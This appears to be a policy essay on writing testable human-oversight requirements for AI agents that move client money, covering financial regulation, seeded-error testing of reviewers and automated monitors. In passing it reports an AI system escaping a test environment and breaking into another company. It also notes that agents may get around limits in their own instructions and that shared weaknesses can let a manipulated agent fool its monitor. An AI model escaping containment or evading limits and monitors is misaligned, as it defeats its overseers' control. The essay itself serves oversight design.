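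The financial evidence probably understates the risk that persuasive explanations will mislead reviewers, because a credit score doesn't come with an argument for accepting it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people who accepted an agent's wrong answer often justified this by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Automated reviewers may have a similar weakness. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier, partly so that a persuasive explanation can't lead to a bad decision. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, had six AI models judge the work of medical agents. Access to the agent's reasoning didn't improve their overall performance, and it lowered their detection of misreported clinical values by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Access to the patient-record system's responses helped considerably. A bank could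 run a similar comparison on its human reviewers by showing half of them the agent's explanation and the other half only the underlying records.

Agents work at speeds between those of trading algorithms and loan decisions. Anthropic found that Claude Code's median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. A supervisor may have time to interrupt a long task, but a short one can finish before they have read the first step. Trading firms rely on automatic limits to cover the time before a person can understand what is happening, and the same reasoning applies to agents.

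Reversibility varies more within an agent's work than in most financial software. Anthropic used a model to classify nearly a million agent actions, and only 0.8% were classified as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If such actions were spread evenly and independently, about 80% of 200-step tasks would still include at least one. But they are probably concentrated in certain kinds of task, so a firm could require approval for irreversible actions without asking its staff to approve the other 99%.

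## How could a supervision requirement for AI agents be written so that it can be tested?

A supervision requirement is testable if an inspector can check, before anything goes wrong, whether a firm meets it. "A qualified person shall supervise the agent" barely meets this standard, because a firm can comply by writing a certificate holder's name on a form. In their guidance on AI agents, authorities ask for more than this but leave most of the details to firms.

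### What authorities ask for now

The most detailed guidance for finance is the FSB's Sound Practice 10, on human oversight. The June 2026 draft asked firms to match oversight to how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable each use of AI is. The final version of 15 October similarly calls for supervision proportionate to the application's risks, complexity and autonomy, according to DIGIT's summary. All 12 of the FSB's practices are voluntary.

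The FSB's draft advice on agents includes several practices an inspector could check for. Firms would give each agent its own identifier, list the actions it may not take or must get approval for, and record its main steps, the tools and data it used, and its criteria for success. They would watch for agents that open more customer records than their task needs. They would also assign monitoring after launch to people who didn't help build the system, and reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions. The FSB also suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve what an agent recommends, although an approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer checked the recommendations.

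The Express Tribune reported that the FSB added risk-based approval triggers in October. These are easy to test. If a firm's limit is £50,000, an inspector can submit a payment of £50,001 and see whether it stops. The decision to stop treating agents as "synthetic employees" also makes sense. Managers often give an employee more freedom after a year of good work, which is reasonable because the same person will probably work much the same way next year. An agent's good record is weaker evidence, because a new version of its model could behave differently the next day.

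The UK relies mainly on accountability. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers both financial firms and technology companies. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI agent even if another company supplied it. They should be able to show that they understand how autonomous the agent is, what risks it creates and what controls it needs, both in real time and under stress. The FCA is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or invest. It also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by a customer's own agent.

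American brokers have no separate rule for AI agents. Ruppert's observations create no new requirements, and FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. According to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA encourages firms to decide where a person must review an agent's work, track what the agent does, monitor its access to systems and limit its behaviour. For generative AI in general, FINRA also suggests logging prompts and outputs and recording which version of the model was used.

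The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main rules on human oversight don't apply yet. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*), but in the training experiments described earlier, a warning alone did little. As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains, the Act also uses "automation bias" narrowly to mean trusting the system's output too much, which doesn't clearly include missing a problem that the system never flagged.

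Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that lawmakers kept this wording when they amended the Act in July 2026. The organisations must also keep logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Six months of logs would not have been enough to trace Betterment's coding errors back to their start.

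National Law Review reports that the same amendment delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. An agent that pays invoices or moves savings isn't on the Act's high-risk list, which in finance mainly covers individuals' credit scores and the pricing of life and health insurance.

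The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management. A system that meets these standards will be legally presumed to comply with the Act, so the unfinished standards could be used to define a test of human oversight.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart isn't an oversight control. It lists better evidence: a named reviewer, their authority to decide, the trigger for intervening, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A firm could have all five even if its reviewer fails to catch any problems.

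### Ten clauses an inspector could check

The table breaks "a qualified person shall supervise" into ten clauses and links each to a failure described in earlier sections.

| Clause | What an inspector could check | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Actions covered | Which actions need approval, and whether any run without it | Robinhood had qualified principals, but its bots made most decisions |
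| Information shown | Whether the screen shows the facts that would reveal an error | Citigroup's trader could see 18 of 711 warnings and a wrong total |
| Competence on this system | Each reviewer's results in a test on this agent's errors | Compliance staff at some trading firms couldn't challenge the algorithms |
| Maximum caseload | How many cases reach each person on duty | A Citigroup desk got 284 alerts in six seconds while also serving clients |
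| Minimum review time | How many approvals were too quick for a careful review | Busy reviewers cut their reviews short, which hides a staff shortage |
| Latency limit | Time from fault to stop in unannounced drills | Knight took about 45 minutes to stop its router |
| Power to stop | Whether a reviewer can stop the agent alone, and has a rule for when to | Knight's staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading |
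| Hard limits | Whether the system rejects actions over the limit, and who can change it | Knight's $2 million limit wasn't connected to the router |
| Logs | Whether records show what the agent did and what the reviewer saw | Betterment lacked accurate records of who had chosen tax-loss harvesting |
| Measured detection rate | The share of seeded errors caught, and the false-alarm rate | Coinbase's contractors cleared the queue, but most of the sampled work failed |

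The clause requiring a measured detection rate is the only one that directly tests whether review works. The other nine help a firm find out why its reviewers miss errors, and limit the damage from errors that get through. The detection-rate clause also needs a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects every payment has a detection rate of 100%.

The minimum review time is the easiest clause to meet dishonestly, since a reviewer can open a case, wait four minutes and click "approve". Some cases are simple enough to approve quickly, so a regulator should treat very quick approvals as a reason to review the cases again, rather than as a breach. The minimum also has to fit the caseload, since nobody can give four minutes to each of 20 cases an hour.

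### A specification for an agent that moves client money

Suppose a wealth manager has an agent that reads withdrawal requests, checks them against the clients' accounts and prepares the payments. It handles 2,000 payments a day. Of these, 1,880 are small payments, averaging £400, to bank accounts the clients have used before. Another 110 are larger or go to a new account, and 10 are above £50,000. A careful review of one payment takes four minutes. These figures are invented, and a real firm would have to measure its own.

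The requirement might read as follows:

1. The agent may pay up to £2,000 to a bank account the client has used before. One reviewer must approve any larger payment and any payment to a new account. Above £50,000, two reviewers must decide separately, and either can reject the payment.
2. The reviewer sees the client's original request, the recipient, the amount, the remaining balance and any recent change of bank details, all taken from the firm's own records. The agent's explanation stays hidden until the reviewer has recorded a first decision.
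3. Nobody reviews live payments before passing a seeded-error test on this agent. The result lapses after a year, or sooner if the firm changes the agent's model, tools or permissions.
4. No reviewer receives more than 60 cases a day or 12 in any hour. Further cases wait.
5. Software flags every approval made in under two minutes, and a second person re-examines a random fifth of them.
6. The firm must be able to stop a faulty agent within ten minutes of its first wrong payment. If nobody answers an alert within five minutes, the payment system stops the agent automatically.
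7. Any reviewer can stop the agent without asking permission, and must do so if two wrong payments seem to have the same cause. The firm may not punish a mistaken stop made in good faith.
8. The payment system rejects unapproved payments that would take the total above £50,000 in any ten minutes, or above £5,000 for one client in a day. Neither the agent nor its reviewers can change these limits.
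9. For seven years, the firm keeps each request, the agent's steps, the information on the reviewer's screen, the decision, the time it took and the version of the model.
10. Each quarter, the reviewers must show that they catch at least 90% of each main kind of error, and they may wrongly reject no more than 5% of correct payments. If they fail on one kind, staff handle the payments at risk of it without the agent until the reviewers pass.

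The latency limit and the hard limit together cap the firm's losses on small payments. These payments normally total about £15,700 every ten minutes of an eight-hour day, so a limit of £50,000 every ten minutes leaves room for a period three times as busy as usual. The firm can lose at most £50,000 if it stops a faulty agent within ten minutes, but could lose £300,000 if it took an hour. The daily limit for each client prevents the agent from splitting a £20,000 withdrawal into ten payments that need no approval.

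These limits belong in the payment system, because an agent might find a way around a limit in its own instructions. According to The Express Tribune, the incidents that worried policymakers include one from July 2026, when OpenAI's technology escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A wealth manager's agent is far less likely to attempt anything like that, but keeping the limits out of its reach takes little effort.

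The ten largest payments need two reviews each, so the firm has to do 130 reviews a day. At four minutes each, they take 8 hours and 40 minutes. Two people would have enough time for that, but the cap of 60 cases means that the firm needs three on duty. Each would spend about three hours a day on reviews, and the spare time keeps the queue short when many requests arrive at once. They can do other work between reviews, as long as they can drop it when a request arrives.

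An inspector can test the latency limit with an unannounced drill. The firm starts a harmless fault, such as duplicate payments of £1 to an account it owns, and times how long staff take to stop the agent. The clock should start at the first duplicate payment, so that the result includes the time they take to notice the fault. Some drills should happen during holidays or staff shortages, as Citigroup's error did.

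The third clause serves the purpose that people often expect a certificate to serve. A general qualification might still be a sensible condition for taking the test, because testing a reviewer who doesn't know what a forged instruction looks like would waste time. If the UK abolishes certification, the test results would also be better evidence of competence than an annual appraisal.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

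A team of reviewers that catches 29 out of 29 seeded errors has shown, with 95% confidence, that its detection rate is at least 90%. If the rate were exactly 90%, the chance of catching all of n seeded errors would be 0.9ⁿ, which is about 4.7% for 29 errors, and a lower rate would make the chance smaller still. A perfect score on 28 isn't quite enough, because the chance is then 5.2%.

The number rises quickly if the regulator wants a higher rate or allows some misses.

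| Detection rate to show with 95% confidence | Seeded errors needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Many good reviewers would fail this test. Someone who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching all 29. If the test uses 61 seeded errors and allows two misses, that person's chance of passing rises to 41%. Firms can reduce unfair failures further by seeding more errors and allowing more misses, but only reviewers who catch well above 90% of errors will pass reliably.

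Few reviewers may be able to meet that standard. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the group with the best display rejected 75.8% of unsafe actions. A reviewer with that detection rate would catch 29 out of 29 about once in 3,000 attempts. A regulator could start with a lower minimum, such as 70%, and raise it as displays and training improve. Or it could keep the minimum at 90% and accept that agents won't be allowed to handle some payments for now. Keeping 90% seems reasonable for client money, because staff can still make those payments without an agent.

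The wealth manager should test each kind of error separately. Suppose the main kinds are a wrong recipient, a wrong amount, a duplicate payment and a forged instruction. If the test had equal numbers of each, reviewers who caught all of the first three but only half of the forged instructions would still score 87.5% overall. With 29 of each kind, the firm needs 116 seeded errors each quarter. That is about 1.4% of the cases reviewers see, which is probably too few to change how they judge the rest.

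A team can get a good result even if one of its reviewers is weak. Catching ten out of ten seeded errors shows only that a reviewer's detection rate is at least 74%. But the firm can combine results over time, and after a year each of the three reviewers would have seen about 155 seeded errors.

This arithmetic assumes that the seeded errors resemble real ones. A reviewer who catches 29 payments of £9,999,999 to a stranger might still miss two swapped digits in an account number. The tests also have to be independent, and 29 versions of the same trick are closer to one test than to 29. The best source of test errors is probably real mistakes, including those that staff caught in time. The FSB already encourages firms to share information about AI incidents and near misses, and a shared collection would give small firms more varied tests than they could write themselves. Someone outside the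 firm should select at least some of the errors, because the firm has a reason to choose easy ones.

### Objections to testing reviewers

The most fundamental objection is that people are mostly unable to do what oversight policies expect of them. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight. He argued that these policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because the presence of a person reassures the public. They also shift the blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint, that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI.

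Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review this case before the agency could go ahead. A measured detection rate supplies some of this evidence if the firm must measure it before launch and faces a consequence for a poor result. Without the last sentence of the tenth clause, a firm could report a detection rate of 30% every quarter and carry on, and Green's criticism would apply to the specification.

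The specification doesn't address the other half of Green's argument. Reviewers who compare payments with instructions could catch every error and still approve a fee that the firm should never have charged, because the agent collected it as instructed. A regulator can test whether reviewers are able to do their assigned job, but someone other than the reviewers has to consider whether the agent should be doing the work. For private firms, the nearest equivalent of Green's public review might be a regulator's permission to use agents for a particular purpose.

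Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests, for example if every seeded payment comes from an account with no history. The firm can make this harder by building tests from altered copies of real requests, sending them through the normal queue and varying when they arrive. It can check whether reviewers recognise the tests by occasionally asking them which of their recent cases were tests. If they guess better than chance, the firm should discard the results and write new tests.

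Reviewers may also be more careful because they know that some cases are tests. This distorts a one-off audit, but it does no harm if the firm seeds test cases continuously, because the extra care is then part of the reviewers' ordinary work. A second team can also re-examine a random sample of approved payments, though the sample has to be large because so few of them will be wrong. The firm should count every real error that clients or banks report later as a miss, and compare these misses with the kinds of error it has been testing.

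Cost is a fair objection. Reviewers would spend less than eight hours a quarter on the 116 seeded errors, so most of the money goes on employing them. Suppose three posts cost £180,000 a year, and designing the tests and running the drills costs another £40,000. Suppose also that the reviewers check 30,000 payments a year and catch 90% of the errors, saving £7,500 for each one caught. Supervision would then pay for itself if more than about one in 920 of those payments were wrong, leaving aside the cost of delays and false alarms.

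If the agent became more reliable than that, the firm could reasonably ask whether it could review fewer payments. It could, for example, raise the £2,000 threshold and show from its records that errors hadn't increased. Testing is harder for a small firm with 100 payments a day, because it would need almost as many seeded errors as a large firm to reach the same confidence. It could pool its results over a year, use a shared reviewing service, or not let its agent handle client money.

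Financial firms also dislike fixed numbers. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large capital-markets firms, asked the FSB for principles-based guidance and opposed turning the FSB's sound practices into prescriptive rules. The association has an interest in flexibility, but its objection has some merit because agents are changing quickly. A four-minute review, for example, could become too short or needlessly long after a redesign of the screen.

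Requiring firms to set and test their own numbers, as they could for staffing ratios in algorithmic trading, would remove much of the problem. Each firm would declare its caseload, review time and latency limit, show the test results that support them, and repeat this after any material change. A regulator could waive the limits on caseload and review time for a firm whose reviewers keep passing the tests, because those limits exist to protect the detection rate. Firms could still choose undemanding numbers, so the regulator would need to set the minimum detection rate itself where client money is involved.

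A limit on the amount an agent can lose before it stops would also need revising less often than a latency limit as agents get faster. If agents become twice as fast, a ten-minute latency limit allows twice as much harm.

### Alternatives to reviewing cases

A regulator could hold firms accountable for results instead of requiring case review. The firm would compensate clients, pay penalties for serious failures and decide how to prevent such failures. The FCA's November expectations tend toward this approach. It avoids token reviewers and would let a firm replace a bored approver with a better payment limit.

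Holding a firm liable for results works best when victims notice the harm quickly and the firm can afford to repair it. Clients usually notice missing money quickly, because they tend to see when a withdrawal doesn't arrive. They often don't notice harm from investment advice quickly, as the Betterment case showed. The firm can't afford the repair if an agent sends away more money than the firm has. A liable firm also needs to know in advance whether its controls work, so it would have good reason to run seeded tests even if no rule required them.

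Another option is to have a second AI system watch the agent and send suspicious actions to a person. The FSB's draft allows for machines doing most of the active monitoring, as long as firms and individuals remain accountable. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, far more than its human testers refused, so the case for automated monitors is strong. They are also faster to test. Software can check 299 seeded errors in minutes, whereas a reviewer spending four minutes on each would need about 20 hours.

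A human reviewer who sees only the cases that the monitor has flagged can't catch errors it missed, and may mistakenly release some that it caught. If the monitor flags 89% of errors and the reviewer releases a fifth of those, together they stop about 71%. The reviewer is still useful, because they also release legitimate payments that the monitor has blocked. But to raise detection as well, they need to see some cases that the monitor passed, including a random sample. The monitor and the agent may also share weaknesses, especially if both rely on the same model, so a misleading document that manipulates the agent could fool the monitor too.

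Narrower permissions are often better than either kind of review, because they prevent errors instead of relying on someone to catch them. The FSB recommends the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. The wealth manager's agent could be limited to bank accounts that staff had already verified as belonging to the client. Staff would still have to check each new account, but only once instead of before every payment. A forged request could then only send clients' money to their own accounts, unless the fraudster had also deceived the staff who verify them. An inspector could test the restriction in an afternoon by asking the agent to pay an unverified account.

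Restricting an agent this way makes it less useful. A client who needs to pay a builder by Friday would have to wait for a member of staff, and a firm that restricts every agent this tightly may have paid a lot for software that does little more than fill in forms. In its draft, the FSB suggests limiting what agents can reach until the firm is confident that they can act safely. Firms could define "confident" with numbers. For example, the wealth manager might let its agent pay new accounts after it handles 299 varied test requests without a wrong payment. The firm would also require the reviewers to have passed their own test on new accounts, and it would withdraw the permission if either result later fell short.
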